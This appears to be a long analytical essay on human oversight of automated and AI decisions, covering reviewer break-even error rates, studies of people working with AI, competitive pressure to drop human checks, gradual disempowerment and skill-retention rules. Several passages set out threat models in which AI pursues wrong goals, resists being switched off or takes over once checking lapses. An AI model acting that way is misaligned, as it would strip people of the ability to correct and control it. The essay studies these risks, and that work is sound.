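Even a reviewer with time to read everything can make results worse, because anyone who can correct a machine's mistakes can also overturn its correct decisions. Suppose a biscuit factory uses software to clear batches for sale, and a person then checks every cleared batch. The reviewer stops 40% of the faulty batches but also throws away 1% of the good ones. Whether this helps the factory depends on how often the software is wrong.

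### The break-even error rate

If the only fault is broken biscuits, selling a faulty batch may cost the factory about as much as throwing away a good one. The table counts both mistakes equally, for every 1,000 batches the software clears.

| Software's error rate | Faulty batches | Errors the reviewer fixes | Good batches the reviewer throws away | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 9.0 | +31.0 |
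| 5% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | +10.5 |
| 2.4% | 24 | 9.6 | 9.8 | About 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | −5.9 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the software improves, there are fewer faulty batches left to find, but the reviewer still throws away about ten good ones.

To find the point where the reviewer stops helping, let e be the software's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The reviewer fixes e × h of all decisions and spoils (1 − e) × f. The two are equal when

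e × h = (1 − e) × f

which gives

break-even error rate = f / (f + h)

This reviewer improves the results if the software is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time (0.01 / 0.41) and worsens them if the error rate is lower.

Skill loss raises the break-even error rate. Suppose that after years of relying on the software, the reviewer catches only 20% of its errors and still throws away 1% of good batches. The break-even rate rises to 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%. If the software is wrong 4% of the time, the reviewer used to fix 16 errors in every 1,000 batches and spoil 9.6 good ones, but now fixes only 8 and spoils just as many. The atrophy and bottleneck claims are therefore connected, because the reviewer becomes less useful both when the software improves and when relying on it erodes the reviewer's skill. A manager who first measures the reviewer after the decline has a sound reason to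 drop the check, even though it used to improve results and retraining might make it useful again.

The result changes if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the fault is peanut in a biscuit whose label doesn't mention it, and missing one such batch costs 100 times as much as throwing away a good one. Each caught error then counts 100 times:

break-even error rate = f / (f + 100 × h) = 0.01 / 40.01

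This is about 0.025%, or one batch in 4,000. Even if the reviewer's catch rate halves, it rises only to 0.05%. So a reviewer who makes decisions less accurate overall can still be worth keeping to prevent rare disasters. But at an error rate of 0.025%, out of every 10,000 batches the reviewer stops one dangerous batch and throws away about 100 good ones. The factory would need years of records to tell whether the reviewer catches 40% of dangerous batches or hardly any.

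These calculations assume the reviewer's habits are fixed, but a sensible reviewer would override a better machine less often. This reviewer's score on Gan and Gan's sensitivity index, d', is about 2.07. With the same d', a reviewer who threw away only 0.1% of good batches would catch about 15% of faulty ones, and the break-even rate with equal costs would fall from 2.4% to about 0.6%. In principle, a reviewer who knows when to trust the machine never has to make the results worse, because they can leave its decisions alone.

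Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as it improves, because the errors that remain may be hard for people to spot too, and because people may check less carefully. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful and did worse at evaluating résumés than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

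### People, AI and both together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on whether people add anything. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The table shows the second comparison.

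| Experiments | Average difference (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a creative task usually includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

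One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows that an AI's error rate alone isn't enough to predict whether a human reviewer will help. Cabrera and others gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly and reached 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. For birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI. By a rough calculation, people must have turned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers on hotel reviews into wrong ones, and fixed at least 63% of its errors on birds.

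Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, skill loss would do more damage than the factory example implies, because a reviewer who lost skill would both miss more errors and overturn more correct decisions.

The comparison with the better partner is demanding, since an employer may not know in advance which partner that is. Margondai and colleagues add that most of the experiments used simple classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) from before today's language models, and that their results varied greatly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies with such feedback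 had somewhat better results, though the paper calls this finding tentative. Showing people the AI's explanations was associated with a gain when they also got feedback and a loss when they didn't.

More recent research suggests that people are poor at judging when to override an AI. The economist Alex Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), described fact-checkers who sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

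Moehring and colleagues also gave an AI to more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was confident and fell when it was uncertain. Moehring explains that the radiologists treated the AI's reading as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray. Both experiments again used classifiers, so they don't show how well people work with a language model.

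### Doctors and language models

In the best-known experiment with a language model, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

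The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians would presumably have scored far higher by handing in the model's own answers, but the trial can't show why they fell short. They may have rejected good advice or never received it. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, while the physicians wrote their own, and only eight of the 50 had been using it at least once a week. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, which readily writes out every point for and against a diagnosis, as a busy doctor might not.

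GPT-4 is now several generations old, and other trials have had different results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, report a benefit for students. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence on realistic cases limited and mixed.

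*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies of doctors working with any kind of AI and finds that most report a benefit. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings, because a doctor with AI can do better than a doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

AI working alone has also improved since GPT-4. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a system built from several models correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or ask colleagues, so the gap would be smaller in a real clinic. As AI improves, people will be the weaker partner in more tasks, which is where combinations of people and AI did worst in the older experiments. Doctors may also have learned to use the models better since 2023, which could offset some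 of that loss.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

People and machines can also do different parts of a job, instead of the person only checking the machine's decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could be a loss.

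MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial described in section 3, is much stronger evidence. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, AI assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found more cancers while doing much less reading.

The final results show that this did not lead to more missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that, per 1,000 women, 1.55 cancers appeared between screenings in the group screened with AI support and 1.76 in the group screened without it. This difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

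The trial shows that this way of dividing the work beats two radiologists, but it had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show whether the division also beats AI alone. Sánchez points out that the trial also didn't measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

Breast screening also shows why counting mistakes can mislead. Among 1,000 women screened with AI support, about eight had cancer. Screening missed one or two of them and raised a false alarm for about 15 healthy women, for a total of about 16 mistakes. Telling all 1,000 women that they were healthy would have produced only about eight. Screening programmes accept the false alarms because a missed cancer is much worse, just as the biscuit factory might discard 100 good batches to stop one that contained peanut.

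Software can do some tasks without a human reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its readings. The program found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease.

### Human-computer teams in chess

People often cite chess as proof that a person and a computer together can beat either one alone. The example comes largely from *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), in which the former world champion described a 2005 "freestyle" tournament where players could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs running three computers finished ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone.

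The amateurs' victory is well documented, but the general claim has less support. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 chess engine (a program that plays chess) to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 and about as many by engines alone. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's choice of move, but their average mistake was slightly larger than the engines'. These figures suggest that the teams and the best engines were closely matched.

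*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) states that freestyle teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best machines in those years. Its own experiments, which had no human participants, paired a strong engine with a program that imitates human players and trained a third program to choose between their moves. They show that such a team can in principle do better than either member.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) examined what the human members contributed, following 112 players who had taken part in tournaments with engines. In ordinary games, a player whose rating was 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the rating made almost no difference. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this skill had little to do with how well they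 played chess. The study compared separate kinds of tournament, so it can't show whether the teams would have beaten engines playing alone.

Since then, the human contribution has become hard to detect. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines freely. Jon Edwards won the world championship that ended in 2022. He wrote in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) that the plans in the winning games were human ideas, which a computer then checked. But *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator Australia, 2022) reports that one of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error and the other was against a player who forfeited nearly every game. Apart from such games, the final produced one decisive result in 120 games.

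Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) gives better evidence that humans contributed before the newest engines arrived. In one game, engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to find. By 2023, Edwards reported, strong events regularly ended without a single win. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that chooses which engine to trust, which had been one of the last jobs left to humans.

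In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) call a person who works with a much stronger machine an "asymmetric error channel", because the person can rarely improve the machine's choice but can still spoil it. The reviewer in the biscuit factory is in the same position when the software is almost always right. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people can still add value by setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions. Chess may make people look less useful than they are elsewhere, because the rules fix the goal, both players can see the whole board, and a perfectly played game probably ends in a draw.

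### What accuracy scores leave out

A reviewer may know facts the machine doesn't have. Suppose a supplier phones the biscuit factory to warn that some flour is contaminated, while the software has only pictures of the biscuits. A test that used only those pictures would miss what the reviewer adds. For a similar reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without doctors. Doctors had already chosen and summarised the facts of each case, so GPT-4 never had to interview a patient or find out which details mattered. But this advantage can shrink if the factory gives its software the supplier's messages or a hospital lets a model question patients.

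Accuracy scores also depend on the chosen goal. Someone has to decide how many broken biscuits are too many, and whether missing a dangerous batch is 100 times as bad as wasting a good one. The factory's owners and a customer with a peanut allergy may choose very different numbers. Margondai and colleagues distinguish this judgement from the skill of checking a machine's work, and think that only the checking skill clearly fades without practice. But people can set a factory's goals once, without reviewing every batch. In medicine, people more often have to decide case by case, because two patients with the same cancer may want different treatments.

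Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. Sánchez notes that an identifiable, licensed doctor is responsible for an unaided diagnosis, while the developer, the hospital and the user share responsibility for a computer-assisted one. A named reviewer gives an injured customer or patient someone to hold responsible, but this is fair only if the reviewer had a real chance to prevent the harm. In a 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, cited by Margondai and colleagues, Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight and that the policies create a false sense of security. The biscuit factory could instead let nobody overrule the software on single batches and make a manager responsible for its overall record, with the power to switch it off.

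## The pressure to decide without people

Suppose two insurers cover small shops against fire and flood. At one, an underwriter approves every policy, usually by the next day. The other lets AI approve policies within seconds. According to the competition argument, the first insurer will end up working like the second or disappear. The argument has five steps:

1. The two companies compete for the same customers.
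2. The underwriter makes approvals slower or less accurate.
3. The company without underwriters wins customers or earns more from each one.
4. The other company drops its underwriters too, or goes out of business.
5. Underwriters lose practice at judging risks, and they lose bargaining power because neither company needs them.

People apply the same argument to armies, governments and AI laboratories. The second step holds for some tasks, since human review can slow a fast process and a reviewer can make the decisions of very accurate software worse. But a company doesn't necessarily gain by removing a person who slows it down.

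### From advice to action

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues against a proposal to keep AI safe by letting it only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, who discussed the idea in 2011, compared such a system to Google Maps, which suggests routes and lets the driver choose. Gwern calls an advice-only system a tool AI and one that carries out its own choices an agent AI.

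Gwern expects agents to win partly because a person who approves each decision limits the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts. As AI improves, a company gains more by removing the person, and may even accept an AI that is worse in other ways. Customers also tend to want results more than advice, as when a driver would rather arrive than get directions.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from, for example by picking the next experiment. An agent can match any tool by choosing not to act, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. But many of Gwern's examples are choices inside the software, such as which part of an image to process most. A program can make those choices while a person still approves everything that affects the outside world. Many arrangements also fall between giving advice and acting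 freely. For example, an insurer could let AI approve small policies and send large ones to an underwriter.

AI companies have moved in the direction Gwern predicted, and many now sell agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual cases and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

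Airline accident records leave out the flights on which a crew corrected a fault, so they can't show how many aircraft would crash without pilots. This weakens one of Gwern's examples. Gwern doubts that human pilots make flying safer overall, because human error causes most airline accidents.

### When dropping the human step pays

Suppose an underwriter's check costs $20 per policy, and each bad policy costs the insurer $50,000. If the check stops one bad policy in every 1,000, it saves an average of $50 per policy, and the insurer would lose money by dropping it. If the AI improves until the check stops only one in 10,000, the saving falls to $5, and the insurer would be better off without the check. Competing companies therefore have a financial reason to keep a human step as long as it saves the company itself more than it costs.

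In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect most human steps to fail this test eventually. They compare a company that refuses to adopt AI to a clothing maker that still uses manual looms. They also describe how competition can make companies careless. Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing, competing with Airbus, did not adequately test a new flight-control system and trained pilots poorly before two crashes killed 346 people.

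Both cases also support the reply that unreliability is expensive, since a jury found Ford liable for deaths in the Pinto. But the penalty came after people had died. Courts and customers have to trace the harm to the company, which is harder when the fault lies in one of a million automated decisions.

The average saving per policy can hide a much larger risk, because software may repeat one mistake thousands of times. If the AI underestimates the flood risk in one region, the insurer could sell 10,000 bad policies there before a flood reveals the error. If each policy led to a $50,000 claim, the insurer would owe $500 million. An insurer with $100 million would go bankrupt, and its customers or the government would bear the rest of the loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the general problem, in which companies keep the gains from AI while society shares the systemic risks.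 Competition can therefore lead a company to remove a human check that is worth its cost to society but not to the company.

Human work can also become more valuable when machines do everything around it. An underwriter who used to approve ten policies a day might now approve 200, and a company might pay much more for that judgement. Higher pay would give people a reason to learn the skill, but it would also give the company a stronger reason to automate the work. Scarcity therefore protects the underwriter only while the AI is not good enough, or while customers or the law require a person.

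Some evidence supports the earlier steps of the argument. Under pressure for speed, the software company that doubled its output let more code skip human review. But the study of that company didn't test whether it took customers from slower rivals or whether those rivals cut back on review too. The prediction that other firms must follow is still based mostly on economic reasoning and comparisons with older machines.

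### The loss of bargaining power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states. Existing rules may add to the pressure, because employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff but have few equivalent obligations for AI.

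They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A student who expects AI to judge insurance risks in five years may not train as an underwriter, so never-skilling could begin before AI can do the job. If enough students decide this way, insurers will run short of recruits and have to rely on AI, even if it turns out worse than expected.

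Kulveit and colleagues worry most about people losing bargaining power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers fund the state, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. If a government drew most of its income from AI companies and used AI for policing, elections might continue while politicians had less reason to care about the result.

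Little of this is visible so far. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of US economic output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. In their simplified model, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, wages could rise now and still collapse later, so wage data can't yet distinguish their forecast from ordinary economic growth. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

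Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which anyone who relies on human decisions can no longer compete. In that world, a company with a human chief executive would lose to one that deferred to AI, and an army with human generals would lose to an army that deferred to AI. In *What we're doing here*, Cotra writes that the blog *Planned Obsolescence* aims to prepare for a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

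Cotra predicted in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. Other forecasters expect much slower change. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that serious estimates of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000%. Forecasts of job losses also differ widely. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that they depend on how quickly AI improves and spreads, how well it can replace people, and how firms and workers adapt.

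In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose work or influence can organise against the cause. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Governments also differ, so a loss of influence in the United States might not spread to the European Union or China in the same form.

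This is a good reason to doubt a worldwide slide that nobody resists, but a weaker reason to expect the resistance to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of early revolts against machines were often short-lived, and expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies. Strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, so people who wait until AI can replace them may have lost their strongest means of resisting.

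### Trading at machine speed

In financial markets, trading programs already make individual decisions without people, because they buy and sell within fractions of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve each trade. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs amplified an ordinary market movement. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes, although prices soon recovered.

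People still had some control because they had decided beforehand when trading should pause. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, which was too short for anyone to study the market. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The broader circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market after a very large fall, did not trigger. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

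People who are able to shut a program down can also fail to use that power well. In August 2012, a faulty software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern cites the case to show how hard it is to intervene when a firm can't involve many people in the process. But 45 minutes is plenty of time to stop a program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm had no proper procedure for such an incident. While trying to fix the fault, its staff removed the new code from servers where it was working correctly, which increased the losses.

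*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The authors point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A trading firm can hand over every individual trade and still decide which shares its programs may buy and how much money they may risk. But to keep that higher-level control, its staff have to notice a problem, work out what to do and act in time. Knight Capital's managers presumably still wanted to make money and still had the authority to stop trading, but their staff couldn't find the fault quickly enough.

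Military decisions are harder to correct afterwards, because nobody can cancel a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "flash war", in which automated defences respond to a false alarm and set off retaliation before people can step in. They suggest that a military leader might accept a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war.

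The choice in that example depends heavily on the 99%, an invented figure. A leader who thought holding back raised the chance of defeat only slightly, or that the enemy would agree to limits, could reasonably choose differently. Such limits are hard to agree on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop competitors within a country from cutting safety, but that this is harder between states, which have no government above them.

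### How dependence could become a catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues use "enfeeblement" for the end of a gradual slide into dependence on AI. People hand over more tasks because it is convenient, and then have little reason to learn how things work. Eventually they rely on AI for basic needs and no longer understand the systems that keep them alive.

People could live comfortably like this while the machines worked, but they would be in danger if the machines failed, were attacked, or pursued the wrong goals. If an insurer's AI broke down for a week, some shops would have to wait for a policy, but if one piece of software ran most of a country's power stations and water supply, an attack on it could stop both. That would become a catastrophe if the failure outlasted the country's reserves and too few people could run the equipment by hand. The shortage of operators would be harder to fix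 if it came from never-skilling than if it came from skill decay.

AI that pursued the wrong goals would create a different problem, because it might keep providing the service. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to switch off AI once power grids or the internet depend on it. People might also lack the skill to notice what it was doing wrong. In the most extreme case Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

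Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose power through disruption alone, without AI seizing it. When a software failure cuts off a city's water, the city has lost control of something it needs, even if the software gained no power.

Small-scale dependence on software already exists. The accounting firm described in section 3 only discovered that its staff had lost skills after it withdrew its software, and Knight Capital's staff couldn't stop a failing program quickly. But no country has yet become unable to run an essential service because AI has replaced everyone who knew how. For that to happen, the skill would also have to disappear from other companies, retired staff and neighbouring countries. This would be more likely if a few similar AI systems spread across the world, but such a loss remains a forecast.

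### Losing autonomy to a benevolent AI

In most versions of the argument, harm comes from AI that fails or serves the wrong goals. Krook argues that people could lose their autonomy, the ability to direct their own lives, even to an AI that acted in their best interests.

Krook makes four assumptions. People have autonomy now, and no reward could make up for losing it. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. People will hand over more decisions to it, until deciding for themselves becomes illogical because it leads to worse results. Institutions will then come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones.

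The first and third assumptions are hard to combine. If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, a person who makes their own worse decisions isn't being illogical, because they are keeping something that matters more than a better result. Krook's conclusion could still follow if people gave up autonomy in pieces too small to notice. Someone might reasonably let software choose their music, then their route to work, then the people they date, without ever deciding to let it run their life.

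Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian power over the money and life choices of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears was in one from 2008 to 2021, mostly under the control of a parent, while she toured and performed complicated shows. Krook uses her case to show how disempowering it is when someone else makes all of a person's decisions, even for that person's own good.

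The comparison has several weak points. Courts impose conservatorships, usually as a last resort, while most people who use AI choose to do so. Deciding less well than an AI also doesn't make a person incapable of deciding. Many people invest worse than a professional would, but no court takes away their savings for that reason. And Spears objected strongly to how the guardian used this power, so the case can't show what people would lose under a guardian who did act in their interests.

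The way Spears's conservatorship ended supports Krook's argument more than the way it began. She needed a judge who was independent of her guardian and had the power to end it. If judges and officials also relied on AI for their decisions, people might have nobody to appeal to.

Handing over a decision can also be a reasonable use of autonomy. Krook cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. A passenger who gives up steering for that much safety still chooses where to go. Krook counters with the example of a car that refuses to take someone to a friend's birthday party because of bad weather. But the passenger in that example loses freedom because the car won't let them overrule it, and a manufacturer or a law could change that.

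Skill loss makes Krook's worry more serious because it can make delegation hard to reverse, even when people chose it freely and nobody has forbidden them to decide for themselves. A passenger who can still drive is free to take the wheel or borrow an older car, but someone who never learned cannot, even if every car still has a steering wheel.

### Slowing AI to a human pace

If competition makes people give up control because they are slower than machines, one response is to slow the machines down. In the best-known example of a delay that may have prevented disaster, the Soviet early-warning system reported on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and he did not pass it on as an attack. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview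 with the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, relays his question of what an AI would have done in Petrov's place.

Petrov's slowness helped because it gave him time to use knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system. A slow officer who trusted the screen would still have reported an attack, and a designer who had thought of the problem could have programmed the system to flag a report of only five missiles as doubtful. A delay is therefore useful mainly when somebody has the skill and independence to use it.

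Cotra describes the same dilemma in AI research. If people check everything AI does, they become a bottleneck, but if they stop checking before they have good reason to trust it, they may give it the power to take over. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

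Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor, without requiring them to approve each of its actions.

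A shared rule also addresses the competition argument. A company that waits alone may lose to one that doesn't, but if every company has to wait, none falls behind by waiting. The rule would have to cover foreign competitors too, or critics could say it gives those competitors the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how much that lead is worth. It disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human intellectual work, is winner-takes-all. Even a country whose AI did what it was told would face catastrophic risks such as misuse and a gradual loss of control.

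Other critics distrust the people proposing the rules. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large AI companies could probably afford the tests and delays more easily than a new competitor. That is a reason to examine who would write the rules and whom they would cover, but a delay could still make AI safer.

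A fixed wait would also become harder to defend as AI research sped up. If a company took 120 days to build each model, a 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most 195 days, or about 1.6 times as long. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle up to 3.5 times as long. The actual slowdown in research would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model in the meantime. But companies would gain more by shortening or evading the wait just when new models were arriving faster and people had more to check.

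## Keeping people able to check and override

A compulsory wait before the release of a new AI model helps only if someone can use the time to find its faults. Employers and regulators can keep people able to do this in several ways, but most address a particular failure. A reviewer who has forgotten how to trace a fault needs practice. One who approves whatever the machine suggests may need to see its suggestion later in the review. Someone with 500 changes to read by Friday needs fewer changes or more colleagues, and practice won't help much.

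### Required practice

Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules against skill loss. The US regulations in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* require a licensed operator at a power reactor to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Those hours include a full tour of the plant and all the shift handover procedures, which also help the operator catch up on the plant's current state.

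Emergencies are rare, so ordinary shifts give operators little practice with them. Operators must therefore also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. Under the standard programme, they rehearse a loss of reactor coolant or electrical power every year, and a faulty automatic control system every two years. They can do this on a simulator that resembles their own plant. The regulator can approve a different programme if the plant designs it systematically around the job.

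The quarterly minimum adds almost no work for operators who work these shifts anyway. For a licensed manager with a desk job, it takes about 11% of a full-time quarter, not counting any tests or simulator sessions.

The rule for airline pilots is much lighter. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, which pilots can do in a simulator. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely do this in a simulator, and many domestic pilots had to during the pandemic.

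This rule protects flying by hand, the skill that pilots seem to keep best. The Boeing 747 pilots in the NASA study steered well by hand but had trouble keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faulty instruments. Three landings give little practice at either task, and the rule doesn't specify how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly encouraged manual flying through advice. It issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that the alert encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes a second alert, issued four years after the first, that urged airlines to encourage manual flying and let crews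 judge when it was safe. In Europe, the recommendations in EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) are still not mandatory. The World Economic Forum article on oversight cites pilots as people who "must regularly fly without autopilot", which is a stronger requirement than any of these documents sets.

Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. The Inspector General also found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to monitor automation stayed proficient at manual flying. The FAA therefore couldn't show whether airlines had followed the advice or whether it had worked.

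The evidence for practice in general is good. Recent flying predicted how precisely pilots flew by hand, and regular training at home helped people keep their surgical skills. There is much less evidence for any particular minimum, such as seven shifts or three landings. Gan and Gan suggest that employers adapt the reactor rules for people who check automated work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch, rather than on hours worked.

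### Planted errors

An employer can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting a known number of them. Gan and Gan suggest adding errors to already verified cases and recording both the errors people miss and the sound cases they reject. Reactor simulators work in a similar way, and programmers have used planted faults in software testing since the 1970s.

These tests can also reveal deference. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 50% of the errors and a checker working alone catches 80%, both with 5% false alarms. In Gan and Gan's model, they should catch about 91% together if their evidence is independent and the reviewers make full use of the checker's. If they catch only 80%, the reviewers add nothing. They may be deferring to the checker, or both may notice the same errors. To find out which, the employer could plant errors that the checker misses and see whether reviewers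 catch fewer of them with the checker on, as happened in the British breast-screening experiment.

Testing the checker alone on fresh cases can reveal a failure that has set off no alarm. If the work has changed so much that the checker no longer recognises common errors, its score will fall.

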